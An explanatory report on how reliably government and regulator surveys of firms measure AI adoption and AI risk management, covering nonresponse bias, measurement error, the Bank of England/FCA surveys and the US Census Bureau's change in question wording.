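# How Reliably Government Surveys of Firms Reveal AI Risk Management Practices

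## How a government survey of firms works and where errors enter

In an establishment survey, someone answers on behalf of a firm or workplace. Governments have used such surveys for decades to measure jobs, wages and sales. Regulators now also use them to find out how firms keep artificial intelligence (AI) under control, and they publish the results as a description of what firms do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. In that survey, 84% of the firms already using AI reported having one or more people accountable for their AI framework.

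A figure like that shows at least that most of the AI-using firms that replied were willing to tick the box. Whether it also shows anything about the firms that didn't reply, or about what the accountable people actually do, depends on how the regulator ran the survey and how each firm handled the questionnaire. Statisticians have studied both, mainly for economic data such as payrolls, and much of what they found applies to surveys about AI.

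### Three ways of asking

Some government questionnaires come from a statistical office, such as the US Census Bureau, which collects answers to compute totals and averages. The office does not supervise the firms and promises to keep each return confidential, so a firm that gives an unflattering answer has no supervisor there to fear. *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that surveys succeed only if respondents know that their data "cannot be used against them". Many American surveys of this kind are also voluntary, which means a firm can ignore them without penalty. Of the ten recurring surveys of establishments listed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), seven are voluntary everywhere, two are mandatory in some states only, and one is mandatory nationwide.

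A regulator survey is an establishment survey run by a body that also supervises, or may penalise, the firms that answer. The regulator may publish only anonymised totals, as the Bank of England does, which hides a firm's answers from competitors and the press. The firm's supervisor can still see them unless the regulator keeps the survey team separate from the supervision team. When answering is voluntary, a firm with something awkward to report can easily decline or describe itself too favourably.

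In a compulsory information request, the authority uses a legal power, and a firm that refuses or lies may face a penalty. Compulsion raises response rates. Dillman's *Procedures for Conducting Government-Sponsored Establishment Surveys* cites figures from 1995 for 20 Census Bureau surveys, in which 84% of firms answered mandatory surveys and 69% answered voluntary ones. Compulsion also gives a firm's lawyers a reason to draft answers that are literally true but no broader than required. An authority that can compel answers does not necessarily have the power to act on them. The Census Bureau, for example, compels some answers but does not supervise firms.

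### How a firm arrives at an answer

In 1984 Tourangeau proposed what is now the standard account of how a person answers a survey question. It has four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant information, judging whether that information is good enough, and communicating an answer. Edwards and Cantor adapted this to firms in 1991. They added the making of records, because a firm's files hold much that no employee remembers, and a step in which the respondent decides whether to rely on memory or look up the answer. In 2000 Sudman and colleagues added the organisation's role in choosing the respondent, deciding how much the task matters, and releasing the finished return.

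*A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (Willimack and Nichols, 2010) sets out the combined model. Its evidence comes from long meetings in 1998 and 1999 with staff at 30 large US companies, which mostly covered requests for numbers. Willimack and Nichols picked the companies by judgment and warn against statistical inference from them. They leave open whether the model also fits questions without numerical answers, which include most questions about AI controls. Still, the organisational steps don't seem to depend on the answer being a number. Following an imaginary question, "Is someone accountable for AI?", through an imaginary insurer helps show how these steps work.

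The process starts with the records the insurer already keeps. Companies told Census Bureau researchers that they record what they need to run the business, satisfy regulators and meet accounting standards. They often don't record other facts. Many, for example, could not find in their files the county where an establishment stood, although the 1997 Economic Census required it. An insurer that has never recorded which of its models a reviewer rejected cannot report how many were rejected, even if its staff are honest.

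The firm then chooses who completes the form. Dillman points out that letters addressed only to a company name may reach a different person each time or be thrown away. At the 30 companies, accountants in a financial reporting group usually completed the form. They were well trained, but many had held the post for two years or less, and some companies gave the form to a new employee as a training exercise. According to *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a respondent needs the authority, capacity and motivation to answer. One person does not always have all three. At the insurer, a compliance officer may have the authority to reply while the engineers have the knowledge.

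How carefully a company fills in the form depends on what other work its staff have. The companies' financial staff put requests from management and investors first, then annual reports and securities and tax filings, then other financial statements, then other regulatory filings. Requests from statistical offices came fifth, ahead only of requests from outside government. Some companies refused all voluntary surveys. Given that ranking, a regulator's questionnaire should get more attention than a statistical office's, and probably from more senior people.

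The respondent must next work out what the question means. Accountants who were unsure about a financial question relied on generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules, which was usually correct. Respondents had more trouble with terms those rules didn't cover. The Census Bureau uses "establishment" for a business presence at one location, but some companies took it to mean a whole division. When two companies had merged and the mailing label carried only one of the old names, the respondent reported only for that part. People who answer questions about AI controls seldom have shared training like the accountants'. One respondent may take "accountable" to mean the executive named in the policy, while another may take it to mean the head of data science, who would have to fix a faulty model.

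To find the answer, the respondent has to know that a record exists, have access to it and retrieve it. If any of these steps fails, the information is unavailable in practice, even though the firm has it. The respondent often asks a colleague, who also has to interpret the question, perhaps from a paraphrase in an email. In repeated surveys, everyone Willimack and Nichols met used the previous return as a guide, which keeps a series consistent but also carries old mistakes forward. For a yes/no question about accountability, answering from memory is easiest, and nobody at the insurer needs to open a file.

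The respondent then judges whether the answer is good enough to report. Company staff who could not find a figure generally estimated it, so they left few blanks. Some split revenue among sites in proportion to payroll, at times without the Census Bureau's knowledge. A statistician who looks at enough returns may spot estimated figures like these, but cannot tell an approximate "yes" from any other "yes".

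Errors can also enter when respondents record their answers. One company objected to reporting percentages in whole numbers because a percentage that rounded to zero could still represent a large amount of revenue. Respondents may also edit their answers towards what looks good or lawful, an error called social desirability bias.

Finally, someone senior may check the return before the firm submits it. At the 30 companies, these reviewers compared it with internal totals and published filings so that outsiders would see a consistent picture. This is useful quality control for revenue, because auditors have checked the published figures, but it may make answers about AI controls less accurate. If the insurer's annual report already describes strong oversight of AI, a reviewer who finds a draft answer expressing doubt about that oversight has good reason to change it to match the report.

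### Firms that are missing from the results

A survey of firms starts with a list of firms to contact. Coverage error arises when that list does not match the firms the survey is meant to cover. BLS works mostly from unemployment insurance records, and the Census Bureau from a register built partly from tax forms. Lists become outdated as firms merge, close or change industry. A financial regulator has a good list of the firms it authorises, but that list may omit technology companies that supply them with AI models.

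Unit nonresponse occurs when the survey body asks a firm on its list to respond and gets nothing usable back. Item nonresponse occurs when a firm answers the survey but leaves particular questions blank or does not really answer them. A low rate of one can hide a high rate of the other. AAPOR's codes for completed cases include the "minimal complete", a return with less than half of the required items, so a survey can have a respectable response rate overall and a poor one on its hardest question.

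Response rates have been falling. An audit by the US Government Accountability Office, *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), found that the response rate for the monthly employer survey behind the US payroll figures fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025. Fewer responses make estimates less precise because chance has a larger effect in a smaller sample. A separate problem is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when firms that don't respond differ from those that do, which a larger sample does not remove.

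Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, give the formula for it:

bias = nonresponse rate × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

Suppose a regulator asks 100 firms whether they have a particular AI control, and 40 answer. Of those 40, 32 (80%) have the control. Of the 60 that don't answer, 30 (50%) have it. The regulator publishes 80%, but the true figure is 62%. The formula gives the same 18-point gap, since it multiplies the nonresponse rate of 0.6 by the 30-point difference between firms that answered and firms that didn't.

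The regulator in this example knows the nonresponse rate but not how the firms that replied differ from those that did not. From the 40 replies alone, the true share of firms with the control could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the other 60 firms has it, to 92%, if they all do. A higher response rate would not guarantee an accurate estimate. If 80 firms had replied, again with 80% reporting the control, but only 10% of the other 20 had it, the survey would still overstate the true share by 14 points. And if the 60 firms that did not reply had resembled the 40 that did, the 40% response rate would have caused no bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which Groves and Peytcheva found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias.

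Koch and Blohm give a second version of the formula, which shows why firms' reasons for not answering matter. It assigns every firm a propensity, meaning a probability of answering. The bias equals the covariance between that propensity and the thing measured, divided by the average propensity. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the 100-firm example, it is 0.072, and dividing by the average propensity of 0.4 gives 0.18, the same 18 points. Bias appears only where the reasons for answering are related to the answer, so it can be large for one question and absent for the next on the same form.

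There is good reason to expect that firms with AI governance practices are also more likely to answer surveys about them. The National Research Council reports that people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate volunteering. This difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by age or sex cannot correct it. By the same logic, a firm with a well-staffed compliance department is more likely both to have written an AI policy and to return the regulator's form. *Challenges in the Treatment of Unit Nonresponse for Selected Business Surveys* reports that larger businesses are also more likely to respond, partly because small ones may not track the details requested and partly because the analysts' procedures favour large businesses. If large firms are also ahead on AI controls, the published share will be too high. Weighting by size can correct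 the part of the error due to firm size, but not the part due to differences in compliance staffing.

Each year BLS revises its employment estimates against more complete workforce data. GAO reports that the February 2026 revision lowered the estimate for March 2025 by 0.5 percentage points. The revision shows how far off a survey with a response rate near 42% was, although it mixes nonresponse with other errors, and BLS has not yet published an assessment of nonresponse in the employer survey. AI regulators can't check a survey of AI controls this way because nobody keeps a complete count of those controls.

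### Wrong answers, and what a tick box covers

Measurement error is the difference between a firm's recorded answer and the true answer. It is random when the errors have no common direction. If some firms overstate their number of AI systems and others understate it, the average over many firms comes out about right. Random errors cancel less well on yes/no questions. If 80% of firms have a control, and 5% of firms with it and 5% of firms without it tick the wrong box, the survey result is 77%, because more firms wrongly answer "no" than wrongly answer "yes".

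Systematic error in firms' answers shifts the results in one direction, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. It may come from a question that most respondents misread in the same way, from answers copied from last year's form, or from the wish to look well run. If a compulsory request got answers from all 100 firms, it would remove the 18 points of nonresponse bias but not this error.

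Survey questions about risk management are especially easy to misinterpret, because "having" a control can mean several things. If an insurer's written policy names an executive as accountable for AI, that control is a documented practice. It is also an operating practice if the firm carries it out as described and has records to show it. In this case, the executive would receive reports on the models, approve or reject them, and leave minutes and signatures. Neither establishes that the control is effective, meaning that it reduces the risk it is meant to reduce, since the executive may approve every model. To judge effectiveness, one would need to know which faulty models the control stopped and which got through.

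The same tick box covers documented, operating and effective practices. Suppose that all 32 firms that reported the control in the earlier example have a written policy, but only 20 could produce records of carrying it out. Then 80% of respondents have a documented practice and 50% have an operating one, although all 32 ticked "yes" in good faith. The regulator cannot tell from the form which percentage it has measured, and it has no percentage for effectiveness.

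Willimack and Nichols suggest, as a rule of thumb, that company data are likely to be good when they match standard accounting concepts, the respondent can retrieve them from accessible systems, and someone can reconcile them with public figures. A payroll total generally meets these conditions. Accountability for AI, by contrast, has no accounting definition and may not be recorded in any system, and a reviewer could compare a firm's answer about it only with the firm's own public statements.

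The same difficulties arise on a smaller scale with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and this framework is itself a documented practice. There are about ten frontier developers, compared with thousands of firms in finance. A government can survey all ten instead of drawing a sample, but a single refusal then means a 10% nonresponse rate, and an average over the other nine is little guide to the practices of the developer that refused. Anonymity is also hard to keep in such a small group, because readers of a table of ten companies can often guess which one gave the unusual answer.

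## The Bank of England and FCA surveys of AI in finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. In a letter to the Chancellor, the UK finance minister, Breeden and Woods, two of the Bank's deputy governors, wrote that the survey gives "vital ongoing insight and analysis into AI use". They added that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. A bank that answers the survey can therefore expect its supervisor to discuss AI with it in person as well.

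| Edition | Firms that answered | Headline figure for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 of 287 invited | 67% using machine learning live |
| 2022 | 71 of 168 invited | 72% using or developing machine learning |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% using AI |
| 2026 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey | 86% using AI |

The first two editions covered machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The later two covered AI more broadly.

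### Who the regulators asked, and who answered

The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) explains how the Bank and the FCA each drew up their own list of firms to survey that year. The Bank aimed to cover every type of firm it regulates, and added a few small firms because it considered them advanced in machine learning. The FCA picked the largest firms by income in each of its sectors, along with the fastest-growing ones. Neither list was a random sample, and both leaned towards firms likely to have taken up new technology.

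The Bank got answers from 47 of its 58 firms (81%) and the FCA from 63 of its 229 (28%). These add up to 110, four more than the published total of 106. Four Bank-regulated firms that sent incomplete responses because they had no machine learning applications might explain the gap, but a footnote describes them as additional to the 47. Whichever count is right, these four firms show how a survey like this can overstate the share of users, because firms with nothing to report stop partway and are left out of the results. If about 71 of the 106 firms used machine learning, putting the four non-users back would lower the share from 67% to about 65%. The 2019 report suggests that other non-users may never have replied.

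The 2022 survey went to fewer firms. According to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), the Bank approached 73 firms, including 17 that were still applying for permission to take deposits, and 51 of the 73 responded (70%). The FCA approached 95 firms, and 20 responded (21%). No small fintech firms or start-ups responded.

Between 2019 and 2022, the response rate fell from 81% to 70% among the Bank's firms and from 28% to 21% among the FCA's. The overall rate rose from 37% to 42% only because the FCA's firms, which respond much less often, fell from 80% of the invitations to 57%. The share of replies from the Bank's firms also rose, from about 43% to 72%.

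The Bank of England published the number of replies to its 2024 survey but not the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. UK banks sent 50 of the 118 replies, insurers 19 and international banks 18. The other 31 came from non-bank lenders, investment firms, payment companies and operators of market infrastructure such as exchanges. Both earlier reports included a warning not to treat the results as representative of the whole industry. The 2024 report's description of its method has no such warning, and its summary states that 75% "of firms" use AI, although the main text limits this figure to firms that responded.

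The regulators published the 2026 results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, reports that they cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. They also described the results as evidence about the participating firms only. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, had told readers that the survey was live and voluntary. Such publicity brings in more replies, but also attracts firms that take part because the subject interests them. A response rate is not very informative if firms can volunteer without an invitation.

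### What firms reported about governance

In 2019, most firms that used machine learning applied their existing framework for model risk management, the process financial firms use to check and approve their statistical models. In the more detailed 2022 questionnaire, 80% of the 51 firms using or developing machine learning reported having a data governance framework, 67% reported model risk management and 29% reported AI auditing. With so few firms, each one changes a percentage by about two points, and the 29% represents 15 firms.

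In 2024 the regulators gave firms a list of 16 governance approaches and asked them to mark every one they used specifically for AI. Over half of the firms reported nine or more. The most common was having one or more people accountable for the AI framework (84%), followed by an AI framework or set of principles (82%) and data governance (79%). The 84% covers only firms already using AI, so it represents about 74 firms, or 63% of all respondents.

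Another question in the same survey makes the 84% harder to interpret. Asked who is accountable for AI use cases and their outputs, 72% of firms named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named the business areas that use the systems. Most named at least three people or bodies. Dividing accountability this way may be sensible, but if a firm names all three groups, a regulator cannot tell from its answer who would have to switch off a faulty credit model.

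In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms using AI or planning to reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models supplied by other companies. A firm that reports partial understanding can also report that an executive is accountable for its AI, even though nobody there may fully understand it.

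Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35%. Limited transparency into external systems was a constraint for 34% of respondents. A bank can describe how it approves a supplier's model, but it can describe how the supplier tested that model only if the supplier has told it, so respondents lack some of the information a regulator would like to have.

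The 2026 survey also came closer than its predecessors to separating what firms have written down from what they do. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems. A regulator that had asked only about policies might have concluded that nearly every firm had AI under control. Monitoring, testing and reviews are closer to operating practice because someone has to carry them out, although a firm could still report them without producing any records.

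Written AI principles seem to have spread. The share of firms reporting AI-specific principles or something similar rose from 63% in 2022 (67% in the text beside the chart) to 82% in 2024 and 94% in 2026. But the 2022 figure covers firms using or developing machine learning, the 2024 figure covers firms using AI, and the 2026 figure covers firms that finished a long questionnaire. The figures on monitoring are even less comparable. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI reported using measures such as accuracy to monitor how well their models worked, while in 2026 only about half reported ongoing monitoring. The results probably differ because firms were asked about metrics in 2024 and about continuous monitoring in 2026, not because so many firms stopped monitoring their models within two years.

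### How far the silent firms could move the results

The 2022 edition allows a stricter test because the regulators published the number of firms they invited. Readers can use that number to calculate worst-case bounds, like the range of 32% to 92% in the earlier example of 100 firms.

In the 2022 survey, 51 of the 71 respondents, the published 72%, were using or developing machine learning, but another 97 invited firms did not respond. The share among all 168 invited firms could be anywhere from 30% (51/168), if none of those 97 firms was using or developing it, to 88% (148/168), if all of them were.

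The governance questions apply only to firms that use or develop machine learning, and nobody knows how many of the 97 firms that did not respond use or develop it. The range is widest if all 97 do, which makes the base 148 firms. Of these, 41 reported a data governance framework, so the lower bound is 41/148 if none of the 97 has one, and the upper bound is 138/148 if all of them do.

| 2022 result | Published | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
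|---|---|---|---|
| Using or developing machine learning | 72% | 30% | 88% |
| Data governance framework, among those firms | 80% | 28% | 93% |
| AI auditing, among those firms | 29% | 10% | 76% |

These ranges assume that every answer is correct and cover only the invited firms, so they don't account for measurement error or any bias in how the regulators chose which firms to invite.

The extreme assumptions are not credible, but a moderate one also changes the result considerably. If the firms that did not respond were half as likely as the respondents to be using or developing machine learning, the share among all invited firms would be 51%, 21 percentage points below the published figure. The Bank and the FCA themselves thought that firms already working with machine learning may have been more likely to respond.

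The uncertainty also differs greatly between the two regulators' firms, which a single combined percentage hides. For any yes/no question put to every firm, the gap between the bounds equals the share of firms that did not answer, which is 30 percentage points for firms on the Bank's list and 79 for those on the FCA's. The survey therefore provides useful evidence about the banks and insurers that the PRA supervises, but very little about credit brokers or wealth managers unless one assumes that the few that answered are typical.

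The same method works on the 2026 results, where 91 of the 196 participants answered only part of the survey. About 99 of the 105 firms that completed the full version reported firmwide AI policies, so the share among all participants could be anywhere from 51% to 97%. About half of the 105 reported ongoing monitoring, which gives a range of roughly 27% to 73%. These ranges don't account for firms that took no part in the survey.

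### Whether adoption rose as fast as the figures suggest

The regulators' figures for the share of firms using AI are 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The 2019 figure was 67%, higher than in 2022. It is the share of respondents that had machine learning in live use, meaning that the technology supported dealings with clients, business decisions or transactions. The 2022 report compared its own 72% with that 67% and described use as increasing, while noting that the samples differed. But the 72% included firms that were still developing their first applications. The 2024 report later gave the 2022 result as 58% using AI and another 14% planning to.

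Measured by actual use, the share fell by nine points between 2019 and 2022, probably because a different group of firms, some of them small companies without a banking licence, answered a somewhat different question. If so, the series can move by nine points or more for reasons unrelated to what firms are doing. A real retreat from machine learning in British finance seems unlikely, especially as the 2022 respondents described more mature applications than those in 2019 had.

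The totals alone cannot rule out that the later rise also came almost entirely from new respondents, with hardly any firm taking up AI between surveys. In 2022, 41 of 71 firms used AI. If the same 71 firms had replied in 2024 with no change in their use, and all 47 additional respondents had been users, 88 of 118 firms would have used AI. That is 75%, the same as the published figure. Under the same assumptions, a further 78 respondents in 2026 would bring the share to 85%, one point below the published figure. Nothing suggests that this happened.

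A change in the mix of sectors probably cannot explain the rise in reported AI use from 2024 to 2026. In 2024, about 95% of insurers and international banks used AI, compared with roughly two thirds of all other respondents. If those rates had stayed the same, insurers and international banks would have had to grow from 31% of respondents to about 70% for the overall share to reach 86%. Self-selection within each sector is a more serious possibility, since the building societies and brokers that chose to respond in 2026 could have been keener on AI than those in 2024, even if the mix of sectors stayed the same.

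The definition changed too. The 2022 questionnaire covered machine learning applications and excluded simple linear regression. The 2024 questionnaire defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including tasks that "previously required human intelligence", and added questions about generative AI. A firm whose only AI was a chatbot for its staff would clearly count as a user under the 2024 definition, but might not have considered the chatbot a machine learning application under the 2022 one.

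That change also reflects real adoption, because many firms acquired such tools after 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases in 2024. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. Firms' stated plans are also consistent with the later results. In 2022, 58% of firms used AI and another 14% planned to, a total of 72%, which is close to the 75% found using it in 2024. Adding the 10% with plans in 2024 gives 85%, close to the 86% found in 2026. Adoption therefore very probably rose, but the size of the increase, 28 points since 2022, is much less certain. The regulators could test it by publishing the change among firms that answered two editions in a row.

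Canadian regulators have found a similar rise in AI use, but at a lower level. In 2023 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent a joint questionnaire to federally regulated institutions. Their report, *AI Uses and Risks at Federally Regulated Financial Institutions* (2024), estimated that about 30% of institutions used AI in 2019 and 50% in 2023, and projected 70% by 2026. The British figure for 2019 was more than twice the Canadian one. Canadian finance may have been slower to adopt AI, but differences in who answered and what counted as AI could also explain a gap of that size, so the two sets of results are not a sound basis for ranking the countries.

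### Why some firms answer and others do not

In 2022 the same questionnaire went to firms on both regulators' lists, and 70% of firms on one list answered, compared with 21% on the other. That 49-point gap is far larger than the 15-point difference in response rates between mandatory and voluntary surveys in the Census Bureau figures that Dillman cites. The comparison is loose because the British lists contained very different kinds of firm, but it suggests that legal compulsion is only one influence on whether firms reply.

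Tomaskovic-Devey, Leiter and Thompson argued in *Organizational Survey Nonresponse* (1994) that an organisation's response to a survey depends on its authority, capacity and motive to respond. The AAPOR guide applies the same scheme to individual respondents. A large bank has all three attributes. It employs people to answer regulators and deals with its supervisors throughout the year. A small credit broker may have one person who understands its software, no compliance department to pass the form to, and little contact with the FCA.

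Close contact with supervisors helps get firms to respond, but it may also affect what they write. In the 2024 report, the Bank of England thanks "the supervisors of surveyed firms for their support throughout the process". This shows that supervisors were involved, though not that they read individual returns. A compliance officer deciding how to describe a weak control would probably have assumed they were involved.

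To measure nonresponse bias directly, researchers need information about the firms that did not answer. Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) has this for its Establishment Panel, a large voluntary survey of workplaces, because it holds administrative records on the workplaces it invites, whether or not they take part. König, Sakshaug and colleagues used those records in *Trends in Establishment Survey Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias* (2021). Among newly sampled workplaces, the response rate fell from 50.2% in 2001 to 34.5% in 2017. Nonresponse bias grew over the same period, mainly because of refusals, while bias from workplaces that interviewers could not reach did not rise comparably.

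If refusals are the main problem, sending more reminders to firms that never opened the email will not solve it. The German records cover matters such as the size and make-up of the workforce, so they cannot show whether firms that refuse have worse AI controls. The British regulators cannot tell either, but they know the size and business of every firm they authorise and could at least publish how non-respondents compare with respondents on both.

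In the German data, bias grew as the response rate fell, but this is not a general rule. Across the 59 studies that Groves and Peytcheva compiled, the response rate predicted bias poorly, though most were of household surveys, so the result applies to firms only with caution. They also found that bias varied more between questions within a survey than between surveys, which fits the British case well. The adoption figure is at high risk of nonresponse bias, because firms without AI have a reason to ignore a questionnaire about it. The risk is probably much lower for a question about which cloud provider a firm uses. Governance questions fall somewhere in between, depending on how far the staff who run the controls also answer the regulator's letters.

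### The case for asking firms to volunteer

The main argument against making the survey compulsory to address these weaknesses is that firms might answer less candidly. Firms have given the Bank and the FCA unflattering answers. Nearly half admitted in 2024 that they only partly understood their own AI, and about half of the firms that completed the 2026 survey did not report monitoring their systems continuously. In 2022, 47% of respondents said the two regulators' rules constrained the use of machine learning, and a quarter named inadequate controls or governance among the top risks. If errors had carried penalties, firms' lawyers might have removed some of these answers.

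However, these admissions carried little risk for the firms. The published results are anonymous, much of the industry gave the same answers, and no firm was admitting that it had broken a rule. A harder test of candour would be to ask firms how many of their AI systems had gone live without the approval their own policies require. Candid answers to easier questions are only weak evidence that firms would answer this one candidly.

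Speed is a clearer advantage of voluntary surveys. The regulators carried out the first survey in the first half of 2019 and published it that October. They also added questions as the technology changed, on generative AI in 2024 and on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in 2026. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms completing the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. A regulator would normally have to consult the industry before imposing a new compulsory return, and the questions about agents might have been out of date by the time it finished. A rough figure from willing firms can be more useful for spotting a new practice early than a precise figure two years later.

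Voluntary surveys also place less of a burden on firms, since they can decline to take part. When designing the first two editions, the Bank and the FCA took account of a principle in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 that regulatory activity should be transparent and proportionate. Even so, only 105 of 196 participants completed the full survey in 2026, so the detailed questions on governance and agents drew far fewer responses than the headline question on adoption.

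A compulsory survey would bring in the missing credit brokers and wealth managers and so narrow the worst-case bounds, but it would not show whether an accountable executive has ever rejected a model. Regulators have to examine firms directly to get that kind of evidence, and the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples of good and poor practice partly from supervisory work.

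## How wording and the choice of respondent change the answer

Nonresponse is the main weakness of the British finance figures, but firms that reply honestly can also give wrong answers. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed a few words in a question about AI, and the reported share of American businesses using it rose from about 10% to about 18%. Economists who study management have measured a related error by asking two people at the same firm or factory the same questions. Few respondents in either case had much reason to lie, so these errors differ from the deliberate misreporting found in surveys about bribery.

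### One question, two wordings

The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million American businesses. According to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the Census Bureau contacts 200,000 of them at a time and returns to each group every 12 weeks. In late 2025, it received about 20,000 responses per two-week round.

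| Period | What the Bureau asked about the last two weeks | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | Did the business use AI "in producing goods or services"? | About 10% at the end of the period |
| From November 2025 | Did the business use AI "in any of its business functions"? | About 18% in December 2025 |

The Bureau had chosen the narrow wording to count substantial uses of AI and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Its researchers found two problems when they interviewed respondents, according to the Bureau's explanation of the change, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question did not apply to them. Others answered "no" and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or research.

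The only respondents who misunderstood the old question were those who thought it did not apply to them. A company that used AI only to screen job applicants was right to answer "no." Anyone who read the published figure as the share of businesses using AI for any purpose was mistaken.

Both problems show up in the results by sector. In professional services, which includes law and consulting, the new wording raised reported use by 10.6 percentage points, from about 23% to 33%. In manufacturing it raised reported use by 7.5 points, from about 5% to 12%, a much larger proportional increase. Manufacturers clearly produce goods, so they had probably understood the old question well and left out the AI in their offices. With the new wording, professional firms appeared less than three times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, down from almost five times.

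Some of the overall jump was real growth, but probably not much. Under the old wording, reported use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point each month. At that pace, growth between September and December would explain about one of the eight points. Firms' plans also suggest that growth was small. Under the old wording, about 14% of firms had expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Even if they had all started immediately, the figure would have stayed below 18%.

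The Bureau could not convert the old answers because it had never asked those firms the broader question. The results now form two separate series, and the Bureau's review of recent trends, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), starts in December 2025. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it would no longer be possible to track adoption from 2023 onwards. The objection has some merit, because a poor question asked consistently can still show whether a practice is spreading.

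A survey body can avoid most of that loss by asking a random half of firms the question in its old wording and the other half in its new wording for a round or two. With 20,000 responses, this would measure the effect of the wording to within about one percentage point. The British regulators, whose adoption figures also span a change of definition, could do the same, but their estimate would be much rougher because they have fewer than 200 respondents.

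Published notes can also keep an old definition after the survey question changes. A Census poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) presents results collected with the new wording, but its note still defines current use as use "in producing goods or services". Anyone relying on the note would conclude that 18% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services.

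Since the change, reported use has risen from about 18% to 19.8% in the two weeks ending 3 May 2026, and to about a quarter by December 2026, when *Fortune* reported the figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The wording stayed the same throughout that rise. Bonney and colleagues put the survey's response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when about 117,000 businesses answered. If 18% of respondents used AI, the share among all businesses contacted could be anywhere from about 2%, if no nonrespondents used it, to 92%, if all of them did. The U.S. Census Bureau weights the results to adjust for nonresponse, but its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* explains that it does not edit the answers, so a "no" from someone who misunderstood the question stays in the data.

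### Why other estimates are so much higher

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that recent estimates of AI adoption by firms differ by more than a factor of ten. The estimates below, all from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, cover much of that range.

| Source of the estimate | Who or what supplied the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Whoever answered for the business | 18% of firms |
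| The same survey, weighted by employment | The same people | 32% of employment |
| US Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 78% of employment |
| US Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers, on generative AI | 41% of workers |
| Ramp | Payments by its business customers | 46.6% of customers |
| UK government survey | The person in charge of technology | 32% of firms |
| UK Office for National Statistics | Whoever answered for the business | 35% of firms with 10 or more staff |
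| The same office's survey of individuals | Employees and the self-employed, on work or education | 55% of workers |

Weighting explains part of the spread. American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of all firms' employees. If every one of them used AI and no smaller firm did, a survey could correctly report adoption as 0.9% by counting each firm equally, or as 56% by weighting firms by their number of employees.

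People easily lose track of the weighting when they repeat a number. Allen explains that the 78% figure from American executives is a share of employment, but the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes it as a share of US firms.

The Census Bureau's data suggest that differences in the samples and in the unit counted explain less of the divergence between the American estimates than Allen thinks. Allen considers them probably the main reason, but when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, adoption rose only from 18% to 32%. The executives' figure of 78% measures nearly the same thing as the weighted figure at nearly the same time, so something else must account for most of the 60-point gap.

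Surveys may get different answers partly because they define AI use differently. The Census question covers the last two weeks, and Allen suggests that businesses used to the old wording may still think it refers to fairly serious uses. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about particular technologies, such as text generation and data processing with machine learning. A list of examples reminds respondents of uses they would otherwise forget, but it may also lead them to count a tool that one employee tried months earlier.

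The answer also depends on who responds. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, who can see across the whole firm. The person who fills in a Census form may know only one department. In the last four rounds of 2025, 10–11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" to the AI question. If all of those respondents' firms used AI, the Census estimate of AI use would be about 29%. The problem is probably worse in big companies, because ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

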